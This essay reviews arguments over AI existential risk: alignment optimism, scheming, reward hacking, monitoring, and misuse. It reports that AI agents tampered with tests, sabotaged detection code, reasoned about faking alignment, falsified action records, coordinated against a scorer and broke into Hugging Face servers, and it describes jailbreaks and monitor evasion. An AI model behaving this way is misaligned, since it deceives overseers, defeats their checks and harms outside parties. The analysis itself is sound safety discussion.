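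Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 carried out the tasks he gave it as well as understanding them, and said that if a stranger helped him, he would take that as some evidence that the stranger cared. He admitted that this evidence was not extremely strong, since future AIs might be much harder to align. Helpful behaviour does seem to justify a little more confidence, but a model that was only trying to get a high score would be helpful too.

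Marks gives an example that makes the order of learning look less reassuring. Suppose that during training, a person presses a thumbs-up button exactly when she is happy with the model's answer. A model that knows about the button could come to care about either her happiness or the button. Marks doubts that happiness is the simpler of the two for a model that understands the world well.

The training signal may also be wrong. Raters reward answers that look good to them, and some answers look good because their mistakes are too subtle to notice. Training then rewards the model for deceiving its raters, and no natural tendency towards good values would correct that. Marks adds that the problem might appear suddenly, because training can't reward a model for fooling its raters until it is clever enough to fool them.

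None of this depends on the two rejected arguments. Marks calls evolution a misleading analogy for many aspects of alignment. He isn't convinced that training will avoid producing a schemer, but he says this is not his main source of p(doom). He worries mainly about what developers actually reward, and someone who accepts everything Belrose and Pope say about counting arguments can still share that worry.

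### Models that keep learning

Byrnes thinks the case for easy control fits language models much better than the kind of AI he expects. If future AI is trained in basically the same way as a modern language model, he finds many of the essay's optimistic claims fairly plausible, though he often finds the pessimistic ones plausible too. But he expects the most powerful systems to learn more like a brain does, by changing their own weights as they think.

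He gives the example of a person who works out something important about string theory while lying in bed. Her brain has changed without any new input from her senses. If an AI can do the same, controlling what it sees and reads gives its developers much less control over what it becomes. Repeated experiments are also less useful, because an AI that has read the morning newspaper is slightly different from the one its developers tested. And a person can keep a secret desire for years without her brain overwriting it, so he sees no guarantee that continued learning would remove a bad aim from a brain-like AI.

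Belrose replied that developers would still have far more control over such an AI than anyone has over a person. They could interrupt its reasoning, make it explain itself in human language or restore it to an earlier state. They could also test it by letting it learn for a while in various environments and seeing how it turned out. She accepted that this kind of learning is less stable, but argued that the instability would harm the AI's abilities as well as its alignment. A critic would have to show that the instability harms alignment much more, and in ways developers would not notice.

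Her reply works best while the system is still in the laboratory. Suppose a company rents out 10,000 copies of an AI and each learns from its work for a month. The company now has 10,000 slightly different systems, but it ran its original experiments on the model they all started from. It could test a sample of them or reset every copy each night, but a reset would also erase the useful things the copies had learned, which customers may well be unwilling to give up for safety.

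Requiring an AI to explain itself in human language helps only if the explanation reflects the reasoning behind its actions. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. This weakens one of the tools on Belrose's list and is the opposite of what one would hope to see if AIs were steadily becoming more controllable. Her other tools don't depend on readable reasoning. Developers can restore or retrain a model whose reasoning they can't follow, provided they learn in some other way that they need to, such as through an incident like the attack on Hugging Face.

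### From one generation to the next

The generational argument needs to hold for AIs much smarter than any person. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Marks asked Belrose and Pope whether they had an argument for this beyond a feeling that building and correcting AIs step by step should work. He guessed that this was his biggest disagreement with them. He wrote that there were reasonable hopes of using each generation to align the next, but without a concrete proposal and an argument for it, he didn't accept that the risk from this problem alone was below 1%.

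Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that the argument depends on what "control" means. If it means that each generation can ensure that the next is aligned in a fairly strong sense, then the new AIs want what their makers want, including safe successors, and are better at producing them. Greenblatt accepts that the process could continue from there.

Now suppose that each generation can only prevent the next from doing serious harm. With monitoring, audits and other safeguards, developers get a lot of useful work out of the new AIs. But these AIs may not want to make their successors safe, and might even sabotage safety work if nobody could tell. So it would be unwise to trust them with that work, even if they are useful for other tasks.

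Greenblatt imagines that every AI smarter than a human is a schemer, and that each one turns on humanity once it is doing tasks that are extremely hard for people to oversee. Developers could control such AIs on easier tasks and get years of good work from them, but the process would fail when the tasks became hard enough. Greenblatt uses this hypothetical to show that AIs can be under control in the weaker sense even if the generational argument fails.

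Present evidence doesn't easily distinguish the two kinds of control. An aligned AI and one that is merely contained will both behave well while somebody is watching and the safeguards work. A long record of good behaviour under supervision is therefore weaker support for the generational argument than it seems. To show that AIs are aligned in the strong sense, developers would need evidence of how they behave when they think they could get away with misbehaving, or a way to read their aims directly. Soares doubts that developers could get the first kind of evidence for very capable systems, because he expects an AI to find ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

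The weaker kind of control could still help a lot. Greenblatt hopes developers can use AIs of roughly human ability to do safety research very quickly, then use the results to align smarter systems. He is fairly optimistic about this but thinks it would take substantial effort. Even if the AIs had exactly human abilities, he would put the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment at something like 15% on the default path, because developers will want to run enormous numbers of them at high speed.

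Greenblatt's doubts are partly about the amount of work. Avoiding a catastrophe from AIs one step smarter than humans might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. He is somewhat optimistic that AIs could do enough of this work if developers can delay the next step by one to three years at the critical time. Whether developers would do so depends on competition and politics, and access to the weights doesn't help to predict that.

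Samin thinks this plan assumes what it sets out to achieve. Aligning a superhuman AI will take a great deal of difficult thought. He would call any system that can do that much thinking in a short time superhuman, even if it consists of many copies of a human-level model working together. People would therefore have to align that system before they could safely rely on it to work out how to align a superhuman AI.

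Greenblatt's distinction partly answers this. Developers only need to get enough good work out of the AIs that do the research while keeping the danger low, which is a more modest goal than aligning them. It may still be hard to reach, because developers would have to recognize good alignment research from an untrustworthy AI, and that research would be valuable precisely because people couldn't easily have done it themselves.

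Vladimir Nesov raised a different problem, which is that humans lack the time to solve alignment because other humans are busy making AI more powerful. If fast AIs take over both kinds of work, the race will be just as close. Greenblatt replied that finding an alignment method that works at any level of ability might take less research than building an AI too powerful to control, in which case speeding up both would still allow alignment to be solved first. Nesov granted that his own argument was a bit simplistic, but still saw no obvious reason why speeding up both would help. Nobody knows which task is larger, and an estimate of 1% depends on assuming either that alignment takes considerably less work or that somebody will slow the development of more powerful AI.

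### Whether good AIs could restrain rogue ones

A failed handover may not end in catastrophe if other AIs can contain the damage. Belrose argued in the comments on Byrnes's post that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for thousands of years. She considered this strong evidence that good AIs will be able to do the same with rogue ones.

This could greatly lower the total risk in the earlier calculation. Suppose again that each of ten handovers has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, but that other AIs contain nine out of ten failures. The risk of catastrophe at each handover falls to 0.1%, and the total falls from 9.6% to about 1%. Someone who thinks other AIs will contain most failures can therefore expect quite a few alignment failures and still give a figure like Belrose and Pope's.

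Several readers thought Belrose had drawn too much comfort from history. One pointed to near misses with nuclear war and to the Spanish conquistadors, who took over civilizations he considered roughly equal to their own. He added that most ruling dynasties have eventually lost power. Another reader asked whether the transatlantic slave trade and the genocide of Native Americans showed that people had not controlled one another well enough. Many of the people who did that harm had the support of the strongest institutions of their time, so they were not rogues whom everyone else was trying to stop.

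Even a perfect record would be hard to interpret, because nobody would be here to count a catastrophe that had wiped out humanity. The critic who raised the conquistadors thought this made it meaningless to estimate the chance of doom from past cases, though another reader disagreed. But smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, so we can still learn something from history about how often people lose control of one another.

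The comparison itself may be a bigger problem. People are roughly similar in ability, and even a brilliant criminal has to sleep, find helpers and hide from millions of others. The critic suggested that humanity's position might be more like that of chimpanzees, Neanderthals or horses after a more capable species appeared. Belrose would answer that good AIs about as capable as the rogues will restrain them. That makes her comparison more reasonable, but it assumes that most powerful AIs are good, which is part of what she and Pope set out to show.

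The critic thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year, which would leave little time to build defences. Belrose called the idea of a sudden explosion in ability "pretty ludicrous", but accepted that AIs might significantly surpass people within a year of matching them, if "significantly" meant something like five times. The critic replied that even without an explosion, there would be trouble if AI improved faster than society could use it to strengthen computer systems, laboratories and other weak points.

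Good AIs also have to stay independent of the bad ones. The critic mentioned Cicero, an AI that conspired with Germany to trick England while playing France in the strategy game *Diplomacy*. Human criminals conspire too, but they don't usually share an upbringing with the police. A developer may run many copies of a single model, and copies with the same training would probably have the same faults. If a training flaw made one copy turn on people, it could affect most of the AIs that were supposed to stop it, and the nine-in-ten rate of containment would no longer hold.

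## Agents trained by results on long tasks

Turner's case against scheming covers models pretrained on text and then adjusted with light RLHF. In a footnote to *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he says that people in the field have feared doom from simply scaling up such models, and he denies that everybody always knew the "real danger" lay elsewhere, for example in models fine-tuned by competing against themselves.

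A commenter, apparently Ryan Greenblatt, asked Turner about training AIs that can reason at length inside the network for an extremely long time in many environments that reward outcomes. The AIs would learn to pursue specific outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. The commenter thought that many people who worry about scheming expect this to be the best way to build powerful general AI, though he didn't find that obvious. Turner agreed that it "could be a very bad idea". He wrote that if you train for agency you may well get it, and it might be broadly scoped. He considered such training more dangerous than pretraining language models, but didn't think it obvious that it leads to doom by default.

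The two kinds of training are hard to separate. One participant in the discussion took light RLHF to mean training that steers a model without teaching it anything qualitatively new, but wasn't sure how real that category was. They suspected that GPT-4 and Claude 3, the leading models of early 2024, had already had quite a lot of reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding. The person who replied, apparently Turner, called this fair and accepted that the risk of schemers grows as developers do more and stronger reinforcement learning.

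The same participant pointed out that if the extra training is light enough to teach an agent nothing new, developers can train another copy of the pretrained model to flag egregiously bad actions, and this monitor will be as competent as the agent. Another commenter doubted this, because some things are easier to produce than to detect, and an agent could spread a scheme over many steps that each look innocent. Either way, such a monitor becomes less useful once reinforcement learning gives the agent skills that the monitor lacks.

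### What reward does to a model

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the developer scores only the final result. A common family of methods, called policy gradients, then changes the model's weights according to

Δθ = α × A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, α for a step size, and π(a | s) for the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*. The last term, the gradient, is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, and the change is larger the further the advantage is from zero.

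Reward enters this formula only through A, so Turner reads reward as something like a learning rate, which controls how strongly each action affects the weights. The formula doesn't give the model a desire for reward. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning typically involves creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal, and Turner called this nonsense. He did grant, as an argument for the other side, that human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement and that people often care to some degree about something close to their own reward.

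Turner's reading removes one reason for fear, but another remains, because the formula also reinforces cheating that earns reward. Suppose a developer sets a coding agent to repair a program 100 times, with a reward of 1 if the program's tests pass and 0 if they don't. The agent fixes the bug in 20 attempts, alters the tests so that they pass whatever the program does in 5, and fails in the other 75. The average reward is 0.25. If the developer measures advantage against that average, as is common, each pass has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. An attempt that tampers with the tests therefore gets the same reinforcement as an honest repair, though honest repairs get more in total because there are four times as many of them.

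If the developer's mistake in setting up the task made the bug impossible to fix, only the 5 attempts that tamper with the tests would pass. The average reward would fall to 0.05, tampering would have an advantage of 0.95, and the update would slightly discourage every honest attempt. These numbers are made up, but a few broken tasks like this in a large training set could teach an agent to look for a way round the test whenever it gets stuck.

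Long tasks make it harder to control what training reinforces. If an agent works for several hours and gets one score at the end, that score can reinforce thousands of actions, including some that the developer would have forbidden if she had seen them. Some habits, such as carrying on after a refusal or looking for extra tools, help with nearly every long task. Training may repeatedly reinforce these habits in different settings, which is one way it could produce the broadly scoped agency that Turner had in mind.

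Turner warns against conflating two things that people call reward hacking. In an OpenAI experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race, because training had directly reinforced the circling. Pessimists often have in mind a future AI that decides for itself to pursue its own reward number, even though training never reinforced that. Turner thinks the boat is poor evidence for this second possibility because the cause is different. Like the boat agent, the agent that tampers with tests has learned a bad habit that training rewarded, and it needn't know or care that reward exists.

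### Whether planning changes this

A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* accepted Turner's account of policy gradients but thought that planning systems are different. These include programs like AlphaGo, which search through possible future moves before choosing one. A model without such a search acts on habits that earned reward in the past, whereas a planning system searches directly for actions that will earn reward. The commenter expected AI to develop toward planning systems and thought most of the danger would come from them.

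Turner agreed that AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, maximizes reward. But he would call a practical system reward-driven only if most of its optimization came from search. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, still played extremely well without search, using its network alone. He added that direct optimization of reward hadn't worked at scale, and asked why anyone expected that to change.

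A critic answered that search corrects the network's errors. For example, a chess network might learn to overvalue capturing pieces, but a program that searches far enough ahead will find that a particular capture loses the game and will not make it. The critic is right that with unlimited search, the network's errors would have no effect and only the true reward would determine the program's moves. But a real program stops searching far short of that and has to rely on the network's evaluations of the positions it has reached.

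Language-model agents now do a lot of planning in words, but this does not make the critic's point apply to them with more force. Nobody writes the training reward into a language model's plans the way a programmer writes the winning condition of chess into AlphaZero's search. The model plans towards whatever its training and instructions have led it to aim at, which could be reward, the task, or something that usually accompanied both.

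Designers of reinforcement learning methods intend them to maximize reward, though deep learning often falls short of that. Another critic thought Turner was wrong to take comfort from this shortfall. If an AI would be dangerous when the method worked perfectly, the critic saw little reason to expect the method's failures to make it safe.

Turner has since changed his mind on part of this. In 2022 he argued that an agent would form its habits before it knew what reward was, so there would be no thoughts about reward for training to reinforce. But language models have already read about reinforcement learning before their own begins. He now considers reward-seeking AI more likely, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic researchers tried to lead a model step by step towards altering its own reward function,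 which it almost never did.

### The hope that imitation would be enough

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that training agents by results on long tasks would not matter much. A commenter on Turner's memo expected imitation of human text to remain the most efficient way to gain new capabilities until AI was very close to human level, while reinforcement learning would mostly steer existing abilities. On this view, developers could use relatively safe models to automate safety research, and would need heavier reinforcement learning only after that research had made it safer.

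The commenter was more than 90% confident that such models could make human researchers obsolete if laboratories were cautious and weren't racing each other. The models would have help from tools, written reasoning and other aids that people can inspect. The person who had asked Turner about long outcome training agreed that such training barely matters if developers adopt it well after that point. He brought up AlphaStar, a program that needed massive amounts of reinforcement learning to play the strategy game StarCraft somewhat worse than the best humans. The commenter replied that AlphaStar was a specialized system with an easily measured reward and much less human data to learn from, and that even it had started by imitating people.

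Developers scaled up reinforcement learning before their models could replace human safety researchers. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said that it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining. Later that year, DeepSeek said that training its V3.2 model after pretraining, which includes reinforcement learning, had used more than a tenth as much computing power as pretraining. These are companies' descriptions of their own models, and the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Still, by these accounts, training after pretraining used somewhere between a tenth and a half of the computing power, which is hard to call light.

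Reinforcement learning may use a large share of the computing power but account for a small share of what the model learns. An agent may work for hours to produce a single score, while pretraining gets an error signal from every fragment of text. One participant in the 2024 discussion noted that most of the learning could still come from imitation even with a massive amount of reinforcement learning. But the risk depends on which habits reinforcement learning adds, and an agent might need little of it to learn that cheating raises its score.

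Part of the 2024 hope has held up better. The person who questioned Turner thought much of the danger came from long reasoning that people can't read, rather than from the outcome rewards themselves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the most advanced models still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. It also found that companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that the systems varied in quality and agents could disable or fool them. The loss of readability that OpenAI reported in September suggests that models' reasoning may not stay readable enough to monitor.

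### Whether cheating spreads

An agent that learns to cheat on coding tests during training may get worse only in that way, or it might also get worse in others. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Anthropic, tested this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training, which they chose because a model could cheat on them.

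At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it began to do badly on tests of its wider behaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheats like its own, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in about half of its answers. Ordinary RLHF on conversations then made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks.

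Surprisingly, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, although it still cheated. The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference on their own. How the model interprets its behaviour seems to matter. A model that cheats against its instructions may learn to act like a character who breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission may learn to treat cheating more like part of a game.

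The experiment shows that narrow cheating can spread, but not how often it does so in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the cheating methods and picked vulnerable environments. Turner could accept these findings, since he allowed that this kind of training could produce broad agency. They are harder to reconcile with the assumption that a model rewarded for passing tests will learn only to pass tests. The experiment also gives developers a simple way to limit the damage.

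### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case outside a designed experiment occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August. The company had been testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. An internal research prototype, which OpenAI didn't intend to release, carried out most of the attack.

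On the same day, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness couldn't be used in that way. Agents stuck with these tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat, and while searching, some found traces of other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated.

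On 8 July one of the agents set up an improvised message board inside a service that OpenAI provided for installing software. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually took part. They soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so any of them could have submitted the right answer. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check and the agents could have cheated successfully within hours.

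They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, interfere with the scoring and alter the records of their actions. One agent, which had the same task as the founder of the board but a larger budget, coordinated much of this work. It had already seen its own flag, so it expected to fail any honest check and had a particular reason to tamper with the records. Hundreds of other agents ended up working on this agent's problem. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it gave out about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it.

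The attack grew out of these projects. Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used them to get into the company's systems. About 700 agents took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues show from the agents' reasoning that they knew this was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, about a week after the attack began. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance of what its agents were doing among the main findings.

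According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and computers that the group could share. At least 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, contained faked records of commands, but all the fakes the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice. The agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

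This evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information. They studied only agents that had joined the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so their figures describe what those agents did and don't measure how likely an agent is to join such a board.

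### Broad aims or narrow ones

Some people took the attack as proof that AIs already want power. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a personal essay by someone who works for an AI safety organization, describes agents with a drive to cheat, escape and "build more power for themselves". Before the attack, the writer put their p(doom) at 5–15%, mostly on gut feeling. They now consider a serious loss of control the default path unless society responds. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives one investigator's personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

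As pessimists have long predicted, the agents gathered credentials, computers and allies because these are useful for almost any aim. But most of what is known about their reasons suggests the narrower aim of getting a passing score. Agents with impossible tasks usually took the lead, and the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out about the scorer. Looking at AI agents more widely, METR similarly found that those facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

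The agents' training could explain much of this. In May, OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent in a training run the impossible task of filling in a spreadsheet from files on the internet that it couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to break through the software service to get them. A few days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note in the same service asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had got onto the internet through a flaw in the service, partly thanks to what others had shared.

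OpenAI says that the agents that found the new way to pass messages in July had been in training while the earlier board and the internet connection were available. They may have learned that looking for other agents and a way out earns reward when a task looks impossible. If so, the attack resembles the boat going round in circles, on a much larger scale. But the agents may have had access to the board and the connection without being rewarded for using them. Settling this would require knowing whether the runs that used the board scored better than those that didn't.

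This explanation does not explain well why the agents recruited "sacrificial" members to end their own runs early so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. If OpenAI scores each run separately, an agent gains nothing by giving up its own score for the group, and training should discourage it from doing so. Some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag, so they may have had little to lose. Even so, the agents seem to have learned something more general than a habit of passing tests, perhaps an idea of teamwork from human writing or a shared aim of beating the scorer. Running the same model on solvable tasks, or on tasks it knows nobody will score, could test this guess.

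An agent with aims beyond its task would have a reason to survive the end of its run, for instance by copying itself elsewhere. The investigators' summary reports no agent doing this, and activity on the board fell away after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. However, in an earlier test in June, an agent had created an account in the software service that would outlast its run. Later agents could use such an account for their own tests, so creating it fits either explanation.

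A narrow aim is reassuring only while the task is short. An agent trying to pass a test by Friday has no use for power that lasts until next year. But if a company tells an agent to increase its profits over the next five years, and training has taught the agent to get results by any means that work, then money, computers and influence will be useful to it for all five years. The same habit that led to a week of break-ins could then lead to something much closer to what pessimists fear, even though the agent never formed an aim of its own. OpenAI draws the related lesson that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, and companies want persistent agents precisely for long tasks.

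People who thought the risk was low because today's models come from imitation and light feedback have reason to raise their estimate given this evidence, though it's unclear by how much. The attack killed nobody, and the agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI also says the safeguards in its products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the attack was partly a failure to apply known precautions. That is easier to fix than a model that no precaution can control, but someone still has to apply the precautions every time.

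### Noticing in time

The months before the attack look a lot like the start of the stage that Barnett and colleagues expect, when AIs sometimes resist control and developers correct the faults. In those months, the faults were visible but easy to misjudge. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting forbidden access to the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to agents in the hacking test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

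Agents had by then gained administrator control of the software service, and their activity overloaded it until it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. The leaders handling incidents still didn't understand how much it mattered that agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and by the evening of 8 July the agents had a new message board.

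## People misusing AI that does what it is told

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, but a government or a criminal could order a similar attack, and an AI that reliably follows instructions would carry it out. Better control doesn't remove this danger and may increase it, because an obedient system is more useful to someone who wants to do harm than one that refuses or drifts off the task. Belrose and Pope left misuse out of their 1% estimate, so a reader who accepts it still has to estimate this risk separately.

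Biderman, whom Turner quotes on his website TurnTrout, predicts that "some asshole" will build an AI specifically to take over the world, which would be an extreme case of misuse. Such an AI could look much like the one pessimists fear, since it would seek power and might deceive people to get it, but its builder would have given it that aim on purpose. The evolution analogy and the counting argument both concern aims that training produces by accident, so refuting them has no bearing on this risk. Good alignment techniques would probably make Biderman's scenario easier to bring about, because they would help the builder instil the aim and keep it in place.

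Most people who misuse AI will use a model that a company trained for ordinary purposes, and the company will usually have tried to prevent misuse.

### Jailbreaks and who controls the model

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One of the best known, "Do Anything Now", had reached its eleventh version by the time Pope wrote about it. Some people take jailbreaks as evidence that nobody can really control AI.

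Pope thinks they show the opposite. A developer uses one method of control, such as RLHF, to make the model behave in a certain way. A user who wants something different then uses another, a carefully worded prompt, and the model typically follows whichever came last. Pope compares this to a ping-pong match, where the ball reverses direction because the players hit it, not because of any tendency of its own.

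Pope seems to be right that a successful jailbreak reveals little about a model's own aims. Sam Marks wrote that he didn't really understand this point in Belrose and Pope's essay, and another reader explained that a person has to carry out the jailbreak, so the model isn't breaking free by itself. But if the model obeys whoever applied control last, as Pope's account implies, misuse is a serious concern, because that person is normally the user and some users want to hurt people.

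Open-weight models give the user still more control, because anyone can download their weights. Belrose and Pope are optimistic mainly because developers can adjust a network's weights directly. Anyone who downloads the weights can also adjust them, and so can train away the model's refusals.

### From access to catastrophe

Misuse leads to catastrophe only if several things happen in turn. Somebody must want to cause enormous harm and have access to a model capable enough to help them do something they couldn't have done alone. The model must have no safeguards, or its safeguards must fail. Defences outside the model, such as software patches, checks on laboratory orders, police work and vaccines, must then fail too. Finally, the harm must grow from a terrible local event into one that threatens civilization.

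Some made-up numbers show how the steps combine. In a given year, 1,000 people ask an AI to help them kill as many people as possible. One in 20 gets real help, 2% of those end up with a working weapon, and one weapon in ten gets past society's defences and kills a great many people. Each attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and the chance of at least one success during the year is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1)^1000 = 9.5%

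If one successful attack in a hundred goes on to threaten civilization, the chance of that is about 0.1% a year.

This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they wouldn't be. If somebody releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, all 1,000 people can get help at once. The chance of at least one successful attack then rises to

1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.1)^1000 = 86.5%

Safeguards inside a model can do a lot of good for years and then stop working for everybody in the same week. Defences outside the model are less likely to fail together. A laboratory supplier's checks, for example, don't depend on which model the customer used.

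People who are fairly relaxed about misuse have different reasons. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggests that the first question about terrorism should be why there is so little of it. His view rests partly on his answer, which is that most people don't want to do it, and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources that a biological weapon requires.

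Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that AI will close this gap between motive and skill. Someone who rents a powerful AI no longer needs to be clever, and he thinks there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability. He expects that if they all had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. Manheim's observation comes from a world in which mass killing is difficult, so it gives only limited reassurance if AI makes it easy.

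Turner worries about misuse by states. A company's safeguards do little to restrain them, because states already have the money and the experts, and some can train their own models. A state's own unwillingness to start and its targets' defences are most likely to prevent such misuse.

### What safeguards on a model can do

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, expect a model's refusals to do little to prevent misuse. They see AI as a powerful tool that will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and they think people can stay in control of it. Their case depends on how institutions adopt technology rather than on how training shapes a model's goals, so they appear here for comparison with the optimists.

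They argue that whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Their example is an attacker who wants to trick an employee of a large company into giving away a password. The attacker uses software to scan social media for personal details, pick a suitable target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. A model that writes the email can't tell whether it is for marketing or for fraud, because only the attacker's software contains the whole plan. To judge better, the model would need to know a lot about its users, and collecting that information would create new security risks.

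Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no amount of work is likely to produce a model that can't be misused, which they compare to a computer that can't be used for anything bad. They accept that refusals slow down casual wrongdoers, but they want the main defences to be outside the model. The defences against fraudulent emails, for example, would be filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work equally well whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

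A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits their account closely. Anthropic believed that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The attackers told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The group broke into a small number of its targets.

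The same case shows the value of safeguards that monitor activity across multiple requests. Anthropic noticed the activity, investigated it and banned the accounts. It also found that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its results, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The figures come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and it didn't publish enough for outsiders to check them properly.

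Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a study of AI-enabled terrorism for Harvard's Belfer Center, is more hopeful about safeguards as a whole. He argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that a developer who controls all access to a model can combine its refusals with filters and monitoring of users. He says this isn't particularly hard to do and makes the model very secure, though not perfectly so. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because they doubt what a model can judge from a single request, and monitoring can detect a pattern across many.

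Casper expects a major attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one whose developer didn't take these precautions. If he is right, good practice at the most careful companies won't determine the risk, because an attacker can use a model from the least careful one.

### The evidence on biological weapons

Biological weapons worry people more than most other kinds of misuse because a disease can spread far beyond where it is released. The early evidence about AI and biology came largely from demonstrations. RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) describes one from 2023, when the scientist and former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande took a sealed container into the office building next to the West Wing of the White House. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly. Casagrande said a chatbot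 had given him the recipe and suggested weather conditions and targets for an attack.

Casagrande's demonstration was alarming, but he was an expert who could tell a good recipe from a bad one and knew how to get the ingredients. It doesn't show what a beginner could have done with the same answers.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial published in February 2026, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience on a series of tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

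However, the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from slightly reducing the chance of success to more than doubling it.

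The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make ordinary people competent virologists over one summer. It is weaker evidence that the models had no effect on the chance of completing the sequence, because only about nine people completed it, too few to detect even a fairly large effect. The models tested are also more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

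For newer models, the evidence comes mainly from the developers. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This suggests that the risk has so far grown most among people who already have laboratories and trained staff. They are far fewer than untrained would-be attackers, but they were already closer to having a weapon. Anthropic is assessing its own product, and it has commercial reasons to find that a model is safe to sell.

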